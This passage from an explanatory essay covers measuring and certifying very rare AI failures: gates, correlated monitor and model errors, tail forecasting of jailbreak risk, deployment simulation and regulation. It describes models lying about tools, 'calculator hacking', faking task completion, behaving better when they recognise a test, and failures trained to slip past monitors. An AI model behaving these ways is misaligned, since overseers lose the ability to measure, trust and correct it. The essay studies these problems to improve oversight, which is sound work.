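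Reviewers make mistakes too, especially when most cases they see are fine. If they wrongly approve 20% of the failures the gate sends them, 180 failures get through in addition to the 100 the gate missed. The operator would then have 280 failures per million decisions, nearly three times the rate based on the gate's misses alone.

Interruptions also add up for agents that take many actions. If a gate stops 1% of actions at random, it will interrupt about 40% of tasks that take 50 actions. Users may respond by approving everything or turning the gate off. Blocking can also mostly affect a few people, such as speakers of the one rare language in which System A fails.

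### Why a gate doesn't reduce the testing needed

The residual failure rate is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{residual failure rate} = \text{base failure rate} \times \text{share of real failures missed}.$$

Blocking risky decisions with a gate seems to greatly reduce the testing needed to prove that a system is very safe. To claim a failure rate below one in a million, a developer could show that the system without the gate fails less than once in 1,000 decisions and that the gate misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those failures. By the $3/n$ rule, this takes 3,000 decisions without a failure and 3,000 failures that the gate catches without a miss. (For 95% confidence in both claims together, it takes about 3,700 of each.) Testing the system and gate together would take three million decisions without a failure.

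The problem is finding 3,000 real failures. If the system fails once in 1,000 decisions, collecting that many takes about three million decisions, and it takes even longer if failures are rarer. More generally, if the base failure rate is $b$ and the target for the gate's miss rate is $m$, the developer needs $3/m$ failures, each of which takes about $1/b$ decisions to find. The total is

$$\frac{3}{m}\times\frac{1}{b}=\frac{3}{bm},$$

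which is the number needed to test the gated system directly. So a gate can make a system 1,000 times safer without making the improvement any easier to prove.

Artificial failures, such as good answers that a developer has edited to be wrong, take much less work to obtain. But as with the staged harmful requests discussed earlier, the claim then depends on how closely they resemble real failures. Suppose the gate misses fewer than one in 1,000 artificial failures, but 5% of real failures are of a kind the developer didn't think of, and the gate misses all of those. The miss rate on real failures could then be about 5.1%, and the residual failure rate about 51 in a million instead of one in a million.

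### When the system and the checker fail together

Artificial failures can mislead even when each one looks realistic, because real failures tend to happen on hard cases. Let $f(x)$ be the chance that the system fails on input $x$, and $m(x)$ the chance that the checker (the score and threshold together) would miss a failure on $x$. If the two fail independently once the input is fixed, the chance that both fail on a random input is

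$$E[f(X)\,m(X)] = E[f(X)]\,E[m(X)] + \text{Cov}\big(f(X),m(X)\big).$$

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to be weak where the system is weak. Suppose the system fails on 10% of a hard 1% of cases and never on the rest, so that its average failure rate is one in 1,000. If the checker's average miss rate is also one in 1,000, the result depends on where the misses are:

| Where the checker misses failures | Chance that both fail |
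|---|---|
| Equally often on every case | 1 in a million |
| 10% of the time on the same hard 1%, and never elsewhere | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% of the time on a different 1%, and never elsewhere | 0 |

In the second row, the checker misses 10% of real failures. But if a developer planted 3,000 bad answers among randomly chosen requests, the checker would miss only about three, because 99% of the requests would be easy. Multiplying the two averages would then understate the joint failure rate by a factor of 100.

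*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models teams that independently write programs to the same specification. Some inputs are harder for every team. For two programs, the average chance that both fail is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance in difficulty, so they fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with an average failure rate of 0.0058. Independence would imply a joint failure rate of 0.000034, but the true rate is 0.0037, so adding the second program reduces failures by only about a third.

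Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to programs developed in different ways. A problem that is hard for one method may be easier for another, so the covariance can be smaller or even negative. In principle, two programs can fail together less often than if they failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could currently justify assuming this in a real application.

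They report one case of negative correlation, from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. In data from a well-known experiment with ordinary programming mistakes, the correlation was positive. This is only one comparison, but it is another reason to be careful about estimating joint failures from planted errors.

So the most accurate checker isn't necessarily the best one. A checker that misses 1% of failures of every kind has ten times the average miss rate of the checker in the table, but it lets through only one failure per 100,000 decisions, compared with one per 10,000 for the checker that shares the system's weaknesses.

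Testing the system and the checker separately can't reveal the covariance, and rare joint failures are hard to observe. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true joint rate were 1,000 times higher, or one in ten million hours, a century of testing would have only about an 8% chance of showing a joint failure.

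### How correlated are language models' errors?

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran the experiment with ordinary programming mistakes in the 1980s. They had 27 people write the same program, and found that the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They ran 48 AI-written programs on a million inputs. On 429 of those inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with 115 expected under independence. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages didn't solve the problem, since in 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, both failed on exactly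 the same inputs.

Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, but much of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures this kind of benefit by dividing the actual improvement by the improvement expected under independence. This can make a large shortfall look small. In the example of the hard 1%, the checker reduces the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. That is 90% of the reduction expected under independence, but the remaining failure rate is 100 times the rate expected under independence.

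Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Suppose a checker approves the system's answer only when it matches the checker's own, and the checker is wrong on half of the questions the system gets wrong. It would approve 30% of the system's wrong answers, compared with 17% if it chose among the wrong answers at random.

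Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. Models used as judges also overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. The researchers recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known correct answers.

Two recent studies found strong correlations between models' errors on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Some of that gap may be because weaker models also voted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude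 and Gemini. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction, but the paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

These studies measured shared errors on exams, forecasts and programs, so they don't show how often a monitor would miss a rare, dangerous action by an agent. But they make it hard to justify assuming that the monitor and the agent err independently just because they come from different companies.

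### Training against the score

A checker's miss rate can also change when developers use its alarms to improve the system. Return to the gate that catches 900 of 1,000 failures. Suppose developers train the system on those alarms, and the number of alarms on real failures falls from 900 to 90. This could happen in different ways:

| | Failures per million decisions | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
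| Before training | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Training removes 810 of the caught failures | 190 | 90 | 100 |
| Training removes 729 and makes 81 undetectable | 271 | 90 | 181 |

The developers see the same number of caught failures in the second and third rows. In the second row, the system is better, but the residual failure rate hasn't changed, because training removed only failures that the gate would have stopped anyway. In the third row, the residual rate has risen by 81%.

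The old miss rate of 10% is wrong in both cases because the gate now misses 53% or 67% of failures. If the developers correctly measured the new base failure rate in the second row but kept the old miss rate, they would claim 19 residual failures per million when there are 100. Rabanser and colleagues warn more generally that optimising for reliability metrics without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security.

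This can happen even if nobody trains on the score. If developers choose between versions of a model by how few alarms they produce, they may pick a version whose failures are harder to detect. An agent that rewrites a blocked action until the gate accepts it can have a similar effect. Ordinary bug fixing can also change which failures coincide. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller, which describe programs that don't change, to programs that change as developers find and remove faults.

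A developer can reduce the problem by keeping one checker out of training and model selection and using it only to measure the result. That checker would still need testing on new failures after each significant change, since two checkers may miss the same failures. An operator can also have people examine a random sample of the decisions that passed the gate. This directly measures the failures that got through, but the count has to restart after each substantial change to the model.

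## Forecasting rare failures across a whole deployment

Checking a random sample of the decisions that passed a gate reveals failures only once the system is in use. Developers would rather know beforehand, but a test of 1,000 queries will probably miss failures that occur once in a million. They can forecast rarer failures by recording how close the model came to failing on each test query and extrapolating from the queries where it came closest. They can also make the test much larger and much more like real use.

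### Extrapolating from near misses

Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. By the $3/n$ rule, this shows only that it complies less than about 0.3% of the time. But its elicitation probability, the chance that it would comply if asked again, might be one in a billion for most of the requests and one in 10,000 for the riskiest. Jones and colleagues use the riskiest few to predict how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set:

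1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. The score rises with $p$ and spreads out tiny probabilities that would otherwise all sit next to zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate what share of all queries would score higher than each. In a test of 1,000, about one query in 1,000 should score above the highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries scoring above $\psi$, the line is $\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative.
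5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, and convert it back to a probability:

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}.$$

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues give some reasons to expect a Gumbel tail, but they don't prove that language models have one.

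On this line, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has fallen by a third, so the line predicts that it will keep falling by a third:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability that one query in that many exceeds |
|---|---|
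| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 6.5% |
| 1 billion (forecast) | 45% |

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries. The forecast is $Q_p(n)$, or 1.7% for 100,000 queries in the example.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 51,000 is above 1%.
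- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once. The researchers simulate this by drawing ordinary queries from the test results and extreme ones from the line. For 100,000 queries in the example, it is about 12%.

Aggregate risk can be high even when worst-query risk is low, because many small chances of failure add up. A developer who only looked for queries that reliably break the model would miss this risk.

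### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the true maximum. They also tried a *log-normal* baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

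The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, forecasts missed by these factors:

| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 47 | 235 |
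| Behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |

Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average miss was a factor of 47, so some misses must have been much larger than that. Larger tests reduced the average miss for worst-query risk from a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000.

In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the chance of one exact harmful answer, which the researchers calculated from the model's word probabilities. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this understates the real risk. In a smaller experiment, they sampled answers repeatedly and checked for a key piece of information. The forecast correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which some later query produced that information more than half the time but no test query had.

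Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose an undesirable action, such as resisting a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were more accurate, but a model's answers may not reflect what it does when it acts on its own. All the models date from 2024, and no forecast covered more than 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion, as in the last row of the example, means extrapolating over a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The extra distance on the plot is small, but a bend in the line anywhere along it would make the forecast wrong.

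### When the tail changes shape

The method assumes that the tail stays straight as far as the forecast goes and that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes.

Even a fair sample can miss rare queries that are very likely to succeed. Suppose one real query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that nearly always works. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of these. The line would then describe only the other queries. It might forecast a worst-query risk of 1.7% for 100,000 queries, even though about ten of them would use the trick and almost certainly succeed.

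Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the error in the forecast score into three main parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G.$$

$T$ is noise from fitting a line to a few random points. With ten points it tends to raise the forecast, which may explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low less than half the time. $C$ comes from curvature in the tail and can be positive or negative. $G$ is positive when the real queries include a rare, risky kind that the test happened to miss, and zero otherwise.

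They tested the forecast on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, where the behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low even though it covered only eight times as many prompts as the test. So the cautious bias that Jones and colleagues found on generated queries doesn't necessarily carry over to real ones.

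Schwarzer and Niekum respond by fine-tuning the model so that the line through its test scores predicts its worst scores on a larger set, while discouraging updates that would make it riskier. In a game where users try to extract a password, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version cut it by a factor of about three on the toxic prompts. As with training against a gate's alarms, the model could learn to fail in ways the score doesn't measure. The password score covered only the first word of a reply, so they also sampled 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 and the trained one in none. This is encouraging, but the largest model they trained had only 8 billion parameters.

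### Measuring very small probabilities

These forecasts depend on knowing each query's elicitation probability, and repeated sampling easily misses small probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where plain sampling is infeasible.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses *importance sampling*. The method samples from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if 50 of 500 altered answers are harmful and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimated rate of harmful answers is $0.1 \times 0.001$, or one in 10,000. On several small open models, the method's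 estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of frontier models usually lack.

They also had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. In many cases, this changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The risk measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk for another, so a test set needs to include the wordings people will use. Angell and colleagues could predict worst-case risk on unseen queries from such measurements, but the unseen set was only about twice as large as the measured one, so this is weak evidence that such predictions would hold across a whole deployment.

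### Replaying past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes a way to estimate failure rates without extrapolating from the tail of a distribution. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the last reply and have an unreleased model write a new one. A separate model grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that fail is the forecast. After release, the researchers grade the model's real replies in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

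They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. It adds that errors in the tail can be "roughly 10x larger". The research paper includes one for GPT-5.4 that was larger still, as these examples show:

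| Failures per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of this behavior's rate was 21 times too low, and assuming no change would have been closer. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change. They beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change.

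The forecasts were more useful for predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across the releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, was right in 7.

OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before release, but the researchers revised them after release, when they had improved the simulation. They hadn't yet looked at the real results, so the revised forecasts were still blind. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the baselines, and both corrections made their method look worse by comparison.

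To find the source of the errors, they also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. In a perfect simulation, the rewritten replies would fail as often as the originals. The differences in failure rates accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that the errors came mainly from copying the live system imperfectly, not from changes in what people asked. But these were successive versions of one product, and a model with new abilities could change people's behaviour much more. The sample also left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's models directly or through its coding tools, and conversations with attached files.

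The forecast and the outcome can also agree closely when both are wrong, because the same grader produced both. If it misses half of all lies about tools before release and half afterwards, the forecast will look perfect even though both rates are half their true values.

### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

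Discovering a new kind of failure takes more examples than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their search would detect any that appeared ten times. With 95% confidence, this rules out any new kind of failure more common than about one in 35,000 conversations, but that limit is still far too high for catastrophic failures.

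Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the skewed sample. A developer could also calculate elicitation probabilities for replayed conversations and extrapolate from the highest, which would at least apply Jones and colleagues' method to realistic queries. Neither approach would reveal a failure that depends on a new tool or ability absent from the old conversations.

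### Models that recognise tests

Replaying real conversations also helps address the problem of *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate can be too low.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it believes it is in real use and 0.01% of the time when it believes it is in a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, its measured failure rate will be about 0.02%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use will be about 0.95%, nearly 50 times higher. Adding more tests of the same kind would make the 0.02% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the failure rate in use.

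Williams and colleagues measured this by showing GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from a test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and 99% to 100% of ordinary tests as tests. The ordinary tests were easy to recognize from their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file with a standard name. The model's written reasoning discussed how people were overseeing it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% to 76% of cases in tests designed to detect scheming or cheating.

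GPT-5.2 identified real and simulated conversations as tests at similar rates, which is a big improvement on tests that the model identifies almost every time. A more capable model might still detect clues that GPT-5.2 missed, or might identify a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Realistic simulation is harder for agents. An agent may call hundreds of tools that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents. Given pairs of real and simulated records, a third model tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had only basic information. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing,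 when the imitating model also had the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

### Can outsiders do the same?

Only the developer has the private conversations this method needs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried replacing them with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. WildChat users agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, so the conversations are two to three years older than the ones the researchers were trying to predict.

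The forecasts for recent OpenAI models were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to the real rate, even though the original conversations came from models that didn't show this behavior.

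It did much worse on six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Its errors on these were about 37 times larger than on the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short, and few resemble an agent's work. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect some kinds of dishonesty. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

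Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Their ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Of the 55 pairs of models that appeared in both, 53 were in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up. This seems likely for WildChat, since a sample of 10,000 would usually miss any failure much rarer than one in 10,000. In addition, the judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured OpenAI's idea of good behaviour.

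Outsiders can roughly estimate how often a chatbot misbehaves in common ways. They still need the developer's help to find out how accurate their estimates are, because the researchers could only calculate the errors by comparing the forecasts with OpenAI's private data.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

A replayed sample gives a failure rate for the mix of past conversations. In an older engineering method, assessors divide the possible inputs into *cells*, estimate how often the system fails in each, and weight each estimate by the share of use that falls in that cell. This is the weighted average from the first section, applied to cells instead of single inputs. Because the weights are separate from the failure estimates, assessors can change them to represent a different mix of use.

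Suppose an agent fails on one in 1,000 tasks that involve deleting files and one in 100,000 other tasks. If deletions are 10% of its work, it fails about 11 times in 100,000 tasks. If they grow to 30%, we can reweight the same two rates to get about 31, without running new tests. Replaying the old conversations would still give about 11, because only 10% of them involve deletions.

Dong and colleagues adapted this method for image classifiers, using cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate each cell's weight from a sample of real use, and its failure rate by testing the classifier on random inputs from that cell. If they find examples with different correct labels in a cell, they cautiously assume that the classifier always fails there.

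In a demonstration on a simple problem, sorting points on a square into two classes, the method used 62,500 cells and estimated a failure rate of 0.49%. Treating all cells as equally common would have given 0.30%, which is too low because mistakes clustered near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common.

However, the classifier got 1.8% of ordinary test cases wrong, nearly four times the estimate. If those cases came from the same distribution as real use, the method was badly overconfident, since its 97.5% upper limit was also 0.49%. One possible reason is that many cells contained no labelled examples. For those cells, Dong and colleagues treated the classifier's most common answer as correct, so a cell where it always gave the same wrong answer would count as error-free.

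Each added measurement multiplies the number of cells, as with combinations of attributes. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore compressed each one into 8 or 16 numbers and tested only a random selection of cells.

It is even less clear what a small cell would be for a language model. A group of rewordings with the same meaning is a natural choice, but Angell and colleagues found that the failure rate can vary enormously within such a group, so each cell would need many samples. Broad cells based on topic, language and available tools are more practical. A developer could sort replayed conversations into these cells and recalculate the total as use changes. As with the reweighting described earlier, this would correct only for changes in how common each kind of task is.

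## Certifying a frontier model for deployment

A developer who replays enough past conversations can estimate how often a model fails in one product. Before that estimate can justify a certificate, someone has to decide which failure rate is acceptable, for which uses, and how good the evidence must be. Older industries have answered these questions for their own equipment, but not all of their answers apply to a frontier model.

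### What other industries require

Aviation regulators start from severity. Their target of one in a billion per flight hour applies only to catastrophic failures, and less serious ones have looser limits. IEC 61508, the standard for safety-related electronics, instead sorts protective functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs):

| Level | Failures per demand, if rarely needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in constant use |
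|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers work out the required safety integrity level (SIL) from the hazard. Suppose a plant would have a serious accident every ten years without an emergency shutdown system, and its regulator tolerates one every 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, so it must meet SIL 3.

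Engineers can often estimate hardware failure rates from records of how quickly parts wear out. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that software failures are *systematic*: they come from a flaw in the design and continue until someone changes it. Standards therefore also require more rigorous development at the higher levels. For example, tests of the most critical aircraft software have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

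Testing can't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, so the target determines how carefully people must build the software. The link between careful building and a very low failure rate is a judgement, although aviation's safety record supports it.

This second kind of evidence is much weaker for a language model. As Khlaaf says, a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A developer could write flawless training code and still get a model that lies about its tools. Many of the usual techniques, such as formal verification, also don't transfer. A certificate for a frontier model therefore has to rely more on testing, which is least informative about the rarest failures.

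### What the law asks for

The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 9 requires providers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level and to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set in advance. Under Article 15, the instructions for use must state how accurate the system is.

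These requirements cover aggregate measures, but the Act doesn't specify values for them or require a risk score for each decision. The nearest equivalent is the human oversight requirement, under which the people in charge of a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output and override it.

Separate rules for general-purpose models require providers of the most capable ones to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, from July 2025, asks providers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate can be a word such as "unlikely". Providers decide whether a risk is acceptable by defining tiers, mainly in terms of what the model can do, and leaving a safety margin, so they can follow the code without stating a failure rate.

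California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) similarly requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, summarise those assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no maximum acceptable probability for such an event. New York's RAISE Act (2025) also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

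Levy and Perl (2026) conclude in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major framework defines acceptable risk in numbers or provides a way to verify it. They seem right about the numbers, although Article 9 of the EU AI Act at least makes providers of high-risk systems commit to a threshold before testing.

### A two-stage certificate

Levy and Perl propose filling this gap by separating the value judgement from the measurement. In the first stage, a public authority chooses the highest acceptable failure probability, $\delta$, and the range of input variation, $\varepsilon$, that the certificate will cover. They compare this choice to setting a speed limit, which society accepts even though some people will die in accidents at legal speeds. In the second stage, testers calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is at most $\delta$.

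The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the model's internals. For a system that recognises pedestrians, they work as follows:

1. Draw random pedestrian images that the system labels correctly.
2. Make many small random changes to each image, such as added noise, and record the system's highest confidence in any wrong label.
3. Check whether these confidences follow a normal distribution, and rescale them if they don't.
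4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the chance that a random change would make the wrong label win.
5. Average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

Step 4 can produce tiny probabilities from small samples. Suppose the wrong label's confidence averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the wrong label wins at 0.5. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and under a normal curve the confidence would reach it about once in a billion times. A few hundred altered images might be enough to fit the curve, but they can't show that it still holds that far from the average. If one change in 1,000 hit a narrow weak spot, a sample of 500 would miss it 61% of the time. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing such a spot could lead to certifying an unsafe system.

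Step 5 is even more limiting. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and for $n$ images and 99% confidence it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2n}}.$$

With a million images the margin is 0.15%, so even a test with no failures couldn't certify a failure rate below about one in 660. Levy and Perl's example applies aviation's one-in-a-billion limit to an automatic braking system. Reducing the margin to one in a billion would take about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images, compared with 4.6 billion failure-free cases under the simpler rule for clean test runs. The limit is per hour, while the tools measure failures per altered image. A camera that processes ten images a second would need a failure rate of about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ per image if failures were independent and each one counted toward the limit. The example illustrates the procedure and includes no measured failure rate.

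The certificate bounds only the chance that a small random change to an image will make a right answer wrong. Step 1 uses only images that the system labels correctly, so a system that misses 2% of pedestrians in ordinary photographs could still get a perfect score. To make an aggregate reliability claim, a tester would have to add the ordinary error rate. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, which are a major concern for frontier models.

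RoMA's estimates are accurate where researchers can check them. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, they were within 1% of exact calculations. In two tests with typing errors in text, RoMA estimated that the model would keep its answer 94.44% and 93.94% of the time, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small when about 6% of cases fail, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

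For language models, the confidences often fail the check in step 3 when the changes are typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer applies. Levy and Perl suggest choosing a nearby set of changes that passes, such as replacing words with similar ones. The guarantee then applies to those changes, but users will still make typing errors, and a developer who can choose the set of changes to suit the method may leave out the ones that cause problems.

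The guarantee covers nothing outside $\varepsilon$, so Levy and Perl would add a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions while the system is running and switches to a safe fallback. A car, for example, might pull over in weather that the certificate doesn't cover. Inputs that the monitor misses can easily cause more failures than the certified rate accounts for. Suppose the system fails once in a million decisions inside the domain, 1% of inputs are outside it, and the monitor misses 1% of those. Then one input in 10,000 is outside the domain and undetected. If the system fails on all of these, its true failure rate is about 100 times the certified one.

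The first stage is probably the more useful half of the proposal. It would make someone state publicly how much failure is acceptable, and regulators could combine it with any sound method of measurement, including counting failures in a random sample of real use.

### Does a general-purpose model have an operating domain?

The proposal assumes that an authority can say what the system is for. Engineers of automated cars do this with an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which the car should work, such as highways in clear weather. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have no such domain and have too many possible applications for anyone to assess their overall risk. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody certifies a generic vehicle for every kind of transport.

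Khlaaf therefore proposes assessing each application separately. Assessors would describe its purpose, the people involved, how the model receives and sends information, the protected groups it might affect and the assets at stake. A model that summarises contracts and also advises on medication would need two assessments. Assessors can use this description to decide where to look for hazards, but Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate each hazard's probability.

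The definition of failure would also have to include harm to people other than the user, because an AI agent can do exactly what its user wants and still harm someone else. In Khlaaf's example, a car must get into the correct lane before a turn, and a separate safety requirement is that it mustn't force other drivers to brake or swerve sharply while doing so.

One possible reply is that developers can measure how people use a model without describing that use in advance. OpenAI's deployment simulations do this for ChatGPT, but a monitor can't determine from a sample of past conversations which new requests are outside the tested range.

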